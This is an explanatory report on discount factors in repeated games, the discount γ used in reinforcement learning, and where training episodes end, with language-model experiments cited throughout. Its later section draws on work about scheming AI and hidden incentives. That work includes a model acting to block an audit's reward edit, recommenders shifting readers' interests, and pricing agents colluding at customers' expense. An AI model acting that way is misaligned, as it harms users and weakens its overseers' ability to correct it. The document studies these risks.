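# Discount factors and planning horizons of trained AI agents

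## What is a discount factor, and how much patience does cooperation need?

In game theory, a discount factor is the weight a player gives to a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. It lies between 0 and 1, and economists usually write it as δ (delta). A player with δ = 0.9 values 10 dollars in the next round as much as 9 dollars today, and a player with δ = 0 ignores the next round. The discount factor matters most when the same players meet repeatedly, because a player can then give up a gain now to keep the other side cooperative later. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much weight the player gives to later payoffs.

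Economists and political scientists developed this theory for people, firms and states, but some of the players are now AI systems that set prices and negotiate for the companies that run them. Whether two such systems will cooperate, or collude at their customers' expense, depends partly on whether anything in them gives weight to future payoffs, as δ does in the theory. Unlike a person, who already has some concern for the future, a trained system has only what its training, instructions and operator have given it, which may be very little.

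In machine learning, an agent is a system that observes its situation and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes, similar to a strategy in game theory. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which an algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that earned more numerical reward. An episode is the stretch of activity over which the algorithm adds up those rewards before it adjusts the policy. A language-model agent is a language model (a system trained to produce text) with software that lets it act over many steps, for instance by sending messages or posting prices.

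### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table below gives the points for the player whose choice is on the left, using the payoffs that *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) made familiar.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
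| Defect | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Both players therefore defect and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. Calling a move "cooperation" here doesn't imply moral approval. Two firms that both keep their prices high are cooperating in this sense, and Axelrod points out that society may well want to stop them.

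Repetition can make cooperation rational, provided that the players do not know which round is the last. Suppose they know that the game has exactly 100 rounds. In round 100, both defect because there are no later rounds to influence. Since they will defect in round 100 whatever happens in round 99, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Even a perfectly patient player (δ = 1) would defect throughout.

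### Two thresholds

With no known last round, a player has to compare endless streams of payoffs. Suppose both players cooperate forever and each gets 3 points a round. The value of that stream, V, is 3 points now plus the value of the same stream starting one round later, so V = 3 + δV, which gives V = 3/(1−δ). At δ = 0.9 the stream is worth 30 points, and at δ = 0.5 it is worth 6.

Now let the other player use grim trigger, the strategy that cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever. A player who defects against it collects 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

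3/(1−δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. In general, the critical discount factor is (T−R)/(T−P), which is the one-off gain from defecting divided by the difference between the best payoff and the punishment payoff. No response to a defection is harsher than permanent defection, so no other strategy can sustain steady cooperation at a lower discount factor.

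Tit-for-tat is milder. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, so a defector can restore cooperation by cooperating for one round while tit-for-tat defects. Near the threshold, the most profitable way to exploit it is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which yields 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a discounted total of 5/(1−δ²). Steady cooperation yields 3/(1−δ), which is at least as much when 3(1+δ) ≥ 5. Cooperation therefore needs δ ≥ 2/3, which is (T−R)/(R−S) in terms of the payoffs. Axelrod gives the same figure and adds that below 1/2 even constant defection beats cooperating with tit-for-tat.

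Against grim trigger, a player with δ = 0.6 earns 7.5 by cooperating and 6.5 by defecting, so it cooperates. Against tit-for-tat, the same player still earns 7.5 by cooperating but about 7.8 by alternating between defection and cooperation, so it cheats. Whether an agent is patient enough to cooperate therefore depends on how its partner responds.

How much patience cooperation needs also depends on how long the punishment lasts. In the lecture notes *Game Theory*, Slantchev (2004) analyzed strategies that defect for a fixed number of rounds and then forgive. The notes use different payoffs (3, 2, 1 and 0), but in both games the gain from one defection equals the loss from one round of punishment, so the same thresholds apply.

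| Response to a defection | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| One round of mutual defection, then forgiveness | No δ below 1 is enough |
| Two rounds, then forgiveness | 0.62 |
| Three rounds, then forgiveness | 0.54 |
| Permanent defection (grim trigger) | 0.50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.67 |

Cooperation also depends on whether players would actually carry out the punishment they threaten. Slantchev shows that with grim trigger they would at any δ from 1/2 up, so long as a player's own defection also triggers the punishment. Once both sides expect defection forever, neither gains by cooperating alone. For tit-for-tat, Magazinnik's *Lecture 5* compares answering a defection, which starts a long series of retaliations, with overlooking it and returning to mutual cooperation. A player with δ above 2/3 would rather overlook it, and a partner who knows this has less to fear from defecting.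 A player with δ below 2/3 would not have cooperated in the first place, so tit-for-tat meets both conditions only when δ is exactly 2/3.

### Valuation times continuation

So far δ has stood for how much a player cares about later payoffs. Later payoffs may also deserve less weight because the players might never meet again. Axelrod combines both reasons into a single weight. In *Infinitely Repeated Games*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham describe two equivalent readings of one discount factor: the player cares less about later rounds, or cares about all rounds equally but faces a fixed chance in each round that the game will end.

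When an agent discounts future payoffs and the interaction might also end, the discount factor δ is multiplied by the continuation probability p, the chance that the interaction goes on for another round. A payoff two rounds away arrives with probability p² and counts for δ² if it does, so its weight today is (δp)². More generally, a payoff k rounds away has weight (δp)ᵏ. In lecture slides on games of unknown length, Luna notes that the time discount and the chance of continuing both shrink future payoffs. The product δp is the effective discount factor, the number to compare with the thresholds above.

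A player with δ = 0.99 is extremely patient, but if the game continues with probability p = 0.4, its effective discount factor is only 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396. This is well under the 0.5 needed for cooperation against grim trigger. The player can expect about 4.97 points from cooperating and 5.66 from defecting, so it defects. Even a player with δ = 1 would defect, because the game lasts only 1.67 rounds on average. For the player with δ = 0.99 to cooperate, p would have to be at least 0.505 against grim trigger and 0.673 against tit-for-tat.

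A player's conduct alone therefore does not reveal δ and p separately. A player with δ = 0.99 and p = 0.4 behaves exactly like one with δ = 0.4 and p = 0.99. Telling δ and p apart often requires looking at what changed. Axelrod cites a manufacturer on the edge of bankruptcy whose best customers start refusing to pay and claiming that the goods are defective. Presumably those customers value next year's money as much as before, but they now think they are less likely to deal with this supplier again.

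### Possible, but not assured

The "folk theorem" is a family of proofs about what patient players can sustain in equilibrium, meaning with strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that they all prefer to an equilibrium of the single round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended this to any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others can hold that player to. With more than two players, their result requires an additional technical condition.

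These theorems show that mutual cooperation is one of many possible equilibria for patient players. Mutual defection in every round is another. Axelrod proves that universal defection is stable at any level of patience, because a lone cooperator among defectors gets a payoff of zero each time it cooperates. Raising δ adds cooperative equilibria without removing the one in which everyone defects.

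Experiments with people support this. The usual method is to end the game at random with a known probability, so the discount factor depends almost entirely on p and hardly at all on the players' impatience. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers and 2,415 participants, who each played several repeated games. By the seventh game, 48.8% of participants cooperated in the first round where cooperation could be an equilibrium, against 13.9% where it could not. Since about half of the participants defected even where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the critical discount factor is a decent guide to the minimum patience cooperation needs but a poor predictor of whether people will cooperate.

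Doubt about the other player explains part of the gap. The threshold of 0.5 assumes that the partner is certain to play grim trigger. If the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, Dal Bó and Fréchette's formula gives a threshold of 0.6 with the payoffs above. *Facing the Grim Truth* replaced the human partner with a robot, in a game where cooperating was the best policy whenever the continuation probability exceeded 0.5. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at a continuation probability of 0.1 to 76% at 0.7, a much steeper increase than when people play each other. About a quarter of first-round choices at 0.7 were still defections, which lost the player money on average.

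Real players may break two assumptions behind the theorems. The first concerns known endings. Fudenberg and Maskin show that cooperation can survive in a long game with a fixed last round if each player sees a small chance that the other is not purely calculating, since each then benefits from preserving that doubt. The second is that δ is a fixed trait. Kochov and Song (2023), in *Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility*, let δ vary with what happens in the game and still derive a folk theorem for patient players, though under some preferences many efficient outcomes cannot be sustained however patient the players are. People may also discount everything that is not immediate by an extra amount (present bias), which changes the calculation again.

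### Four requirements inside one word

The earlier comparison between 3/(1−δ) and 5 + δ/(1−δ) gives a player a reason to cooperate only if four separate conditions hold, and people often use the word "patience" for all four.

To cooperate, the player must value later payoffs, which is what δ measures in the strict sense, and expect the interaction to continue. Its choice depends on its own estimate of p, so an agent that wrongly believes each round is the last will defect even in a game that runs for years.

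The third requirement is foresight. A player has to anticipate the punishment that follows a defection, which is the string of 1s in the second half of the comparison. An agent that assumes its partner will keep cooperating regardless compares 3 points a round with 5 and defects at every value of δ. Greater patience strengthens its incentive to defect, because the imagined gain is 2/(1−δ), which is 4 points at δ = 0.5 and 20 points at δ = 0.9.

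The fourth is memory, and it is mainly a requirement on the other side. Axelrod assumes that players can recognise each other and remember how they have interacted so far. If the partner cannot, no retaliation will come, and the forecast of 5 points a round is simply correct. A perfectly patient and far-sighted agent should defect against a partner who forgets. (How much an agent needs to remember depends on the strategy. Tit-for-tat requires only the last round.)

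People and firms usually meet all four requirements, so economists seldom list them separately. The owners of a petrol station, for example, want next year's profit and expect to be open next year. They can guess how the station across the road would respond to a price cut, and they remember how it responded last time. These capacities occur together because running a business or living an ordinary life requires all of them.

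An AI agent's weighting of later payoffs, expectation that the game will continue, foresight and memory can vary separately because they have different origins. Its weighting of later payoffs may come partly from the training discount, a number engineers choose to shrink later rewards during training. Its expectation that the game will continue may come from a sentence in its instructions. Its foresight depends on what it has learned about how others react, and its memory depends on whether the surrounding software stores earlier rounds and shows them to it. A language-model agent might explain grim trigger correctly but start each session with no record of earlier defections. A simple pricing program might have a complete log of its competitor's prices but be designed to maximise only today's sales.

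Foresight is the only requirement for cooperation that has a known substitute. Axelrod, in a chapter with the biologist William Hamilton, argues that bacteria can sustain cooperation without foresight because natural selection preserves behavior that drew helpful responses in the past. Trial-and-error training could have a similar effect. An agent might avoid defecting because defection earned less reward during training, without predicting retaliation.

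An agent that defects in a long game may discount later payoffs heavily, expect the game to end, fail to anticipate its partner's response, or face a partner that keeps no record of past moves. Each cause needs a different fix. Telling an agent that the game will probably continue won't make it cooperate if it gives later payoffs no weight. To find the cause, an experimenter has to change one of these four factors and hold the others fixed, for example by raising the stated chance of another round while keeping the payoffs, the partner and the record of past moves the same.

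## What does the discount used in training do to the trained agent?

The training discount, written γ (gamma), is the most obvious possible source of the weight a trained agent gives to later payoffs. It shrinks a reward for every step between the action and the reward it led to. γ enters formulas the same way as δ, but engineers often choose its value for reasons unrelated to patience.

### The discounted return and Q-learning

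Reinforcement learning tries to raise the discounted return. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey, give the standard definition, which written out is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here, t is the current step, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the current action, and Gₜ is the discounted sum of rewards from Rₜ₊₁ onward. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and with γ = 1 all rewards count equally.

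Q-learning is a simple method for learning which actions lead to high returns. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from taking action a in situation s and choosing the best-looking actions afterwards. After every step the algorithm corrects one estimate:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the situation it is now in, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the old estimate.

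Suppose the old estimate is 10, the action's reward is 3, the best estimate in the next situation is 12, and α = 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the update moves the estimate toward 3 + 0.9 × 12 = 13.8, from 10 to 10.38. With γ = 0, the update moves it toward 3, from 10 to 9.3.

Over many repetitions, these corrections carry later rewards back to earlier actions. If punishment arrives three steps after a defection, it first lowers the estimate for the step just before it, then the one before that, and eventually the estimate for defecting. The agent can therefore learn to avoid defecting through trial and error, without foreseeing the punishment. How much the punishment lowers the estimate for defecting depends on γ.

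### How far ahead does γ reach?

Two conversions make γ easier to interpret. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …. The half-life, ln(0.5)/ln(γ), is the number of steps by which a reward must be delayed to count half as much as an immediate one.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 |
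| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 |

Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but with less weight the further away they are. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has 37% of its full weight, and one 300 steps away has 5%.

How long a horizon lasts depends on the length of each step. DQN, the DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games in 2015, used γ = 0.99 and chose an action every four frames, so its horizon of 100 steps covered less than seven seconds of play. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, had steps of 0.133 seconds. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an experiment that took an agent trained at a horizon of 180 seconds (γ of about 0.9993) and continued its training at longer horizons. The agent's win rate rose up to the longest horizons tried, 6 to 12 minutes. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness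 in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a γ of 1 − 1/6300, which is a horizon of about 14 minutes in a game that lasts 40 minutes on average.

For a language model, what counts as a step matters even more. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three options: a single token (a word or piece of a word), a complete response, and a whole interaction with many responses. If γ is 0.999 per response, a reward 20 responses away keeps 98% of its weight, but if the same γ applies per token, a reward 5,000 tokens away keeps only 0.7%. A model can easily produce that many tokens in one long piece of reasoning.

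If one round of a repeated game takes n training steps, the number to compare with δ is γⁿ, the weight γ gives the next round. For a negotiation round of 5,000 tokens, γ would have to be at least 0.99986 per token for that weight to reach the 0.5 that cooperation against grim trigger requires. Even when γ is very close to 1, the weight on the next round can therefore be far below the threshold.

### Why engineers discount at all

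One reason for discounting is mathematical. In a task that never ends, a policy that earns 1 per step and a policy that earns 2 per step both have an infinite undiscounted total, so we cannot use the totals to tell which policy is better. With γ = 0.99, the discounted totals are 100 and 200.

Discounting also reduces noise. Chance affects every reward that follows an action, so a learner that adds up 1,000 rewards has trouble telling how much any one action contributed. If each reward varies independently by the same amount, the variance of an undiscounted sum over 1,000 steps is 1,000 times that of a single reward. At γ = 0.99, the variance of the discounted sum is at most about 50 times that of a single reward, however long the task.

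A very high γ can make learning fail. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) reports that TD3, a standard algorithm, failed on a task of limited length when γ was above 0.99, even though the undiscounted total reward was finite.

An agent with a poor model of the world can do better by looking less far ahead. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) separate the discount that defines success from the discount the agent uses to plan. They generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with 10 situations and 2 actions, and scored policies with a discount of 0.99. The planner had to estimate how each problem worked from between 5 and 50 short samples of experience. On average, the best planning discount was below 0.65, and it rose as the planner got more data.

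Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, in which a learner mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns. With γ = 0, the best policy is to take the highest immediate reward, whatever the planner believes about what follows. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some beliefs about the world, so a planner with mistaken beliefs has more ways to choose a bad one. A short horizon excludes many of those policies, though it also excludes some good long-range plans. In these experiments, an engineer who wanted to maximize reward discounted at 0.99 would have got better results from an agent that planned with a discount of 0.6. The value of γ used in training can therefore be a poor guide even to what the designer wants.

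### Tasks that never end

Some tasks, such as managing a warehouse or setting a shop's prices, have no natural last step. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting is the wrong approach to these "continuing" tasks when the agent relies on function approximation. Such an agent computes its actions from a limited set of adjustable numbers, as a neural network does, instead of looking them up in a table with a separate entry for every situation.

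The argument starts from the usual definition of an optimal policy, one whose discounted return is at least as high as any other policy's in every situation. Such a policy always exists if the agent can use a table that stores a separate choice for each situation. A neural network usually has to trade off performance between situations, because changes that improve it in some make it worse in others. If each of two policies has a higher return in some situations, the definition doesn't rank one above the other, so there may be no optimal policy for training to find.

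One remedy is to rank policies by an average over situations, which requires a weight for each situation. Weighting only the starting situations makes little sense for an agent that may never return to them, so the natural alternative is to weight each situation by how often the agent visits it. Naik and colleagues show that this average equals the policy's average reward per step divided by (1−γ). The same policy then ranks highest at every γ below 1, so γ no longer affects the goal. They conclude that engineers should maximise average reward directly.

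Common algorithms such as Q-learning pick the action with the highest discounted estimate in each situation, so γ changes their choices. If γ is above some critical value, the resulting policy will also maximise average reward. But that value depends on how long actions take to have their effects, which the engineer doesn't know in advance, and most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) restates these objections but notes that a γ close to 1 can work well when the best action is clearly better than the others.

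The choice of objective affects whether an agent cooperates. Against grim trigger, cooperating earns an average of 3 points a round and defecting earns 1, because the single payoff of 5 has no effect on an average over endless rounds. An agent that maximised average reward would therefore cooperate, like a player whose δ is close to 1. But the argument covers only continuing tasks. Naik and colleagues accept the plain sum of rewards as a natural goal for tasks that end, and language-model training consists mostly of such tasks.

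### What γ do language models get?

Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks for training language models by reinforcement learning use a discount factor (γ) of 1, and that researchers have rarely explored other values. Each response has a maximum length, so the total reward stays finite without a discount. The reward also usually comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With γ = 1, a correct answer earns the same reward however long it took, while a lower γ favors shorter answers.

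The choice of algorithm reinforces this default. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), one of the dominant methods, has the model attempt the same task several times, then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. When engineers apply GRPO to tasks with many turns, they usually treat the whole interaction as one action. Liu and colleagues point out that this effectively fixes γ at 1, because a single action has no later steps to discount. *EPO* (2025), which uses a different method, also sets γ = 1 for its multi-turn tasks.

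Some recent methods do discount rewards. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) shrinks later rewards turn by turn. *Learning When to Think* (2026) lists several variants of GRPO that add a discount, mostly to penalise length. Its own method uses a different discount for each mode of reasoning.

Liu and colleagues trained a small model to guess a number from 1 to 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. Lower values of γ led to fewer guesses and moved the model closer to binary search, the best strategy, which halves the range with each guess. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) applied the discount only to reasoning tokens. On a set of school mathematics problems, responses became 22% shorter for one model and 13% shorter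 for another, with almost no change in accuracy.

In *ProCredit*, by contrast, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that discounting did harm. They trained models of three sizes to do tasks across several apps, such as rearranging a user's alarms, and compared γ = 0.95 per turn with γ = 1.

| Model size (parameters) | Tasks completed, γ = 0.95 | Tasks completed, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5% | 71.5% |
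| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs. The gap for the smallest model is about as large as the variation between runs, but the other two gaps are clearly larger. Ma and colleagues call the cause a "length tax". At γ = 0.95, every extra turn, useful or not, cuts the credit that earlier turns get for later rewards by 5%. On the hardest tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model used 24 turns instead of 31, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%.

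The difference probably lies in whether the extra steps were needed. A long attempt in the guessing game is a sign of a bad strategy, but a hard task across several apps may take 30 turns. Ayoub and colleagues prove a result that fits both cases. For a finite set of policies, there is a threshold for γ, below 1. Above it, the optimal policies succeed as often as possible and, among equally successful ones, finish soonest. Below it, a quick but less reliable policy can be optimal. For example, if one approach succeeds 90% of the time in 10 turns and another succeeds 99% of the time in 20, the slower one has the higher discounted return only if γ is above about 0.99. Training at 0.95 would therefore favor the less reliable approach.

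In all these experiments, a lower γ mainly makes the model finish sooner. When the only reward comes at the end, the discount rarely affects whether the model gives up a gain now for larger gains later, as δ does for a player in a repeated game. Training with γ = 1 means only that delay within the episode was not penalised. Training never counts rewards that come after the episode ends, whatever γ is.

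### What behavior reveals about γ

Suppose an agent can take 1 unit of reward now or wait three steps for 2 units. Waiting is worth 2γ³, which exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.79. If the agent waits, and it maximises its discounted return, an observer learns only that γ is above about 0.79. Well-trained agents with γ = 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9999 would all wait.

More choices can narrow the range. If the same agent refuses to wait ten steps for 2 units, its γ must be below about 0.93. But a choice does not always set a single upper or lower limit on γ. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the left branch is best for very small and very large values of γ and the right branch is best in between. For example, if the left branch gives 1 unit now and 2 more after 20 steps, and the right branch gives 2 after three steps, the right branch is better only when γ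 is between about 0.80 and 0.95, so an agent that goes left might have been trained with γ = 0.5 or with γ = 0.99.

Behavior is even weaker evidence of the training discount when γ is near 1. Above the threshold that Ayoub and colleagues identify, every γ has the same set of optimal policies, so observing a perfectly trained agent in that task could not show which of those values was used.

Inspecting the agent's internals may not reveal γ either. A Q-learning table does contain a trace of it. In the first example, the estimate for waiting would be about 1.46 at γ = 0.9, and someone who knew the rewards could work backwards from that to γ. But the agent uses the estimates only to pick the action with the highest one. A language model trained with GRPO has no such table. If its engineers used a discount, γ changed the size of the updates during training, but the trained model doesn't use it.

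After training, an agent keeps the habits that training strengthened, but it does not compute discounted returns unless it continues to learn, as some pricing algorithms do. The models that Ma and colleagues trained with γ = 0.95 still finished test tasks early, even though no reward was at stake. This shows that a training discount can have a lasting effect, in this case a tendency to use fewer turns. The experiment did not test whether those models would also prefer a small payment today to a larger one next month.

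An agent can therefore cooperate more or less in a repeated game than its γ would lead us to expect. An agent trained at γ = 0.99 may defect because no partner in its training ever retaliated, or because it failed to learn over such a long horizon. A program trained with γ = 0 to copy the moves of a tit-for-tat player would cooperate with a cooperative partner, even though its training gave later payoffs no weight.

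## Where does an episode end, and can training reward behaviour across the boundary?

Rewards that arrive after an episode ends don't affect training, so a trained agent's patience depends partly on where the episode ends. Engineers usually choose a natural unit as the episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this unit the intuitive episode. He distinguishes it from the incentivised episode, the period after an action over which training directly pressures the model to take consequences into account.

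The incentivised episode depends on how training works, regardless of what the engineers call an episode. Training adjusts a model using gradients, which are calculated changes to its internal numbers that make well-rewarded actions more likely. If no gradient depends on anything that happened more than ten minutes after an action, the incentivised episode is at most ten minutes. In a training run from January to July, it can last at most six months.

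Carlsmith gives an example where the intuitive episode and the incentivised episode may differ. Each day is one intuitive episode, in which the agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. An agent that always gives gets 10 points a day, while one that always takes gets 1. The incentivised episode is one day if training nevertheless pushes the agent to take, and longer than a day if training pushes it to give.

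The same mismatch occurs in language models. Training a model to predict the next token also favours internal calculations that help it predict later tokens, because the model reuses them there. The incentivised span is therefore longer than a single prediction, which someone might intuitively call an episode. The incentivised span can also be shorter than the intuitive episode. *Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that reinforcement learning strengthens each action according to its discounted return. At γ = 0, that return is a single reward, even in a game of 100 moves.

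### An agent that plays against its past self

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes an experiment much like Carlsmith's example. The agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which its "partner" is its own previous move. It receives the following rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
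| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step, so a player with δ above 0.5 would cooperate. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The researchers set γ = 0 and measured how often the agent cooperated anyway.

Defection was the desired result in this experiment, because Krueger and colleagues wanted to know which training methods keep an agent short-sighted when its designers intend it to be. They were worried about systems such as news recommenders, which could improve their accuracy by changing readers' interests instead of predicting them better.

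The plain version used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. The agent could not see its last move, and its policy was a single number, the probability of defecting. It almost always learned to defect.

Carlsmith is not sure why the benefit of a good start doesn't affect what training reinforces. In his example, suppose half of all days begin with a gift of 10 points, so that the average reward is 5.5. On a good day, even giving earns 10, which is 4.5 above average, so training reinforces it. On a bad day, giving earns 0, which is 5.5 below average, so training discourages it. Across both kinds of day, giving earns 0.5 less than the average reward and taking earns 0.5 more, so training favours taking overall. The effect of the good start cancels out, provided that today's choice is statistically independent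 of yesterday's.

Population-based training violates this condition. It trains many learners in parallel and, every T steps, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. Krueger and colleagues kept γ at 0, scored each learner on its reward at the last step of each T-step interval, and tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated more than they defected.

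Cooperation appeared even at T = 1, when the selection step uses only a single reward. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago, so it is probably earning 0, while a habitual defector is earning −1/2. Copying the highest earners therefore tends to copy cooperators, even though the procedure never adds up rewards over time. To test whether counting rewards over more steps can also matter, the researchers replaced the copying with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximised the sum of the last T rewards. Cooperation then emerged only when T was above 1.

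Some Q-learners cooperated even without an outer layer. With γ = 0, this version of Q-learning averages the rewards that have followed each action. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the average would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But an agent that usually repeats its previous move mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and mostly defects after defecting, which earns −1/2. The two averages can then be almost equal, and in 10 of 30 runs the agent settled into cooperating most of the time.

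The researchers got that result by giving each agent an artificial memory of defecting after a defection and setting its first "previous move" to cooperation. Without a contrived start of this kind, the Q-learners always learned to defect. Still, the cooperation persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. Inferring patience from those agents' moves would give an effective discount factor of 0.5 or more, although they were trained with a discount factor of zero.

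The remedy was context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the game at every step, so the reward for cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. In the population experiments, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain training, except with 10 learners and T = 1, where cooperation still reached 20%. With swapping, no Q-learner cooperated most of the time.

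These results are old and come from tiny agents. A workshop version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, dates from 2019. Krueger later proposed running the test on language models, in *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*. One option is to describe the game in a prompt, but a model might cooperate because of the wording or because it imitates far-sighted people in its training text. The other is to train the model further on the game with γ = 0. Krueger would treat cooperation after that training as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous. The proposal included no results.

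### Language models that get several attempts

More recent work deliberately trains language models to trade reward between episodes. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LaMer, a training method that gives a model up to three attempts at the same task. The task resets after each failure, but the model keeps a record of earlier attempts and its own written reflections on them.

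LaMer uses one discount factor for steps within an attempt and another, 0.6 by default, between attempts. A success on the second attempt therefore adds 0.6 to the return of the actions in the first, and a success on the third adds 0.36. If each attempt is an intuitive episode, the incentivised episode covers all three. The table compares LaMer with the strongest standard method, which rewards each attempt separately. Both methods started from the same 4-billion-parameter model.

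| Task | Solved on first attempt, standard | Solved on first attempt, LaMer | Solved within three, standard | Solved within three, LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop (simulated shopping) | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, the LaMer model does worse on the first attempt but better overall, as one would expect of an agent that uses its first attempt to gather information. Both methods trained on the same number of attempts, but LaMer divided them among first, second and third attempts, so its model had less practice at first attempts, which may partly explain why it does worse on them.

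The discount between attempts has the same form as δ, and a higher value was not always better. The best value was 0.6 for Sokoban and Webshop, and about 0.9 for MineSweeper. Other researchers have changed how attempts are rewarded. *MAGE* (2026) keeps the two discounts but rewards each attempt for its improvement on the previous one. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes an objective that counts only the final attempt, so the model can explore in the earlier ones without losing reward.

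LaMer shows that training can teach a language model to give up reward in one episode for reward in a later one. Each later episode is another try at the same puzzle, with no other player who could retaliate, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model would give up reward to preserve a partner's goodwill.

### Other routes across the boundary

For training to reward behaviour across an episode boundary, something must carry over from one episode to the next, and the training method must credit the later reward to the earlier action. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), as in LaMer, the task resets but the transcript of earlier episodes stays in the model's context, so early actions can affect later success. The previous move also carried over in the prisoner's dilemma experiment, but plain REINFORCE still produced defectors.

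Engineers can accidentally extend the period over which training rewards behaviour. Carlsmith warns about going back to edit an old episode's rewards, for example after an audit. Gradients would then depend on whether anyone made the edit, so training could favour a model that acts to prevent it, long after the intuitive episode was over.

An outer loop that selects among models can reward far-sighted behavior if the score it uses reflects the effects of earlier behavior and those effects fall on the model that caused them. Carlsmith imagines engineers who have 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, then keep the agent that did best in the final game. If an agent could sacrifice early games to do better in the last one, this selection would favor agents that did so. Context swapping works against this kind of selection because the benefit of an agent's earlier behavior goes to a competing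 agent.

Retraining on data the model has influenced is a third route. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service in which showing people an article increased their interest in similar ones, and dissatisfied readers visited less often. Readers' interests drifted even under ordinary training, because the researchers built that into the simulation. When they also copied the most accurate recommenders every 10 steps, accuracy rose faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Context swapping did not help here, probably because the copies of the service diverged and each came to need a different recommender.

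Retraining favors a tendency to shape the data only if the changed data benefits that tendency more than its alternatives. If a recommender makes readers easier for every possible recommender to predict, it gains no advantage over the others.

Developers also select models when they decide which version to release. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that any pattern in a model gains influence to the extent that the behavior it produces causes it to be selected, and that earlier discussions paid too little attention to developers' choices. A company that kept whichever pricing agent earned the most over a year would favor agents that avoid price wars, even if it had trained each one on a single day's profit. Selection has this effect only if the company measures results over a long enough period and the agents differ in how they treat the future.

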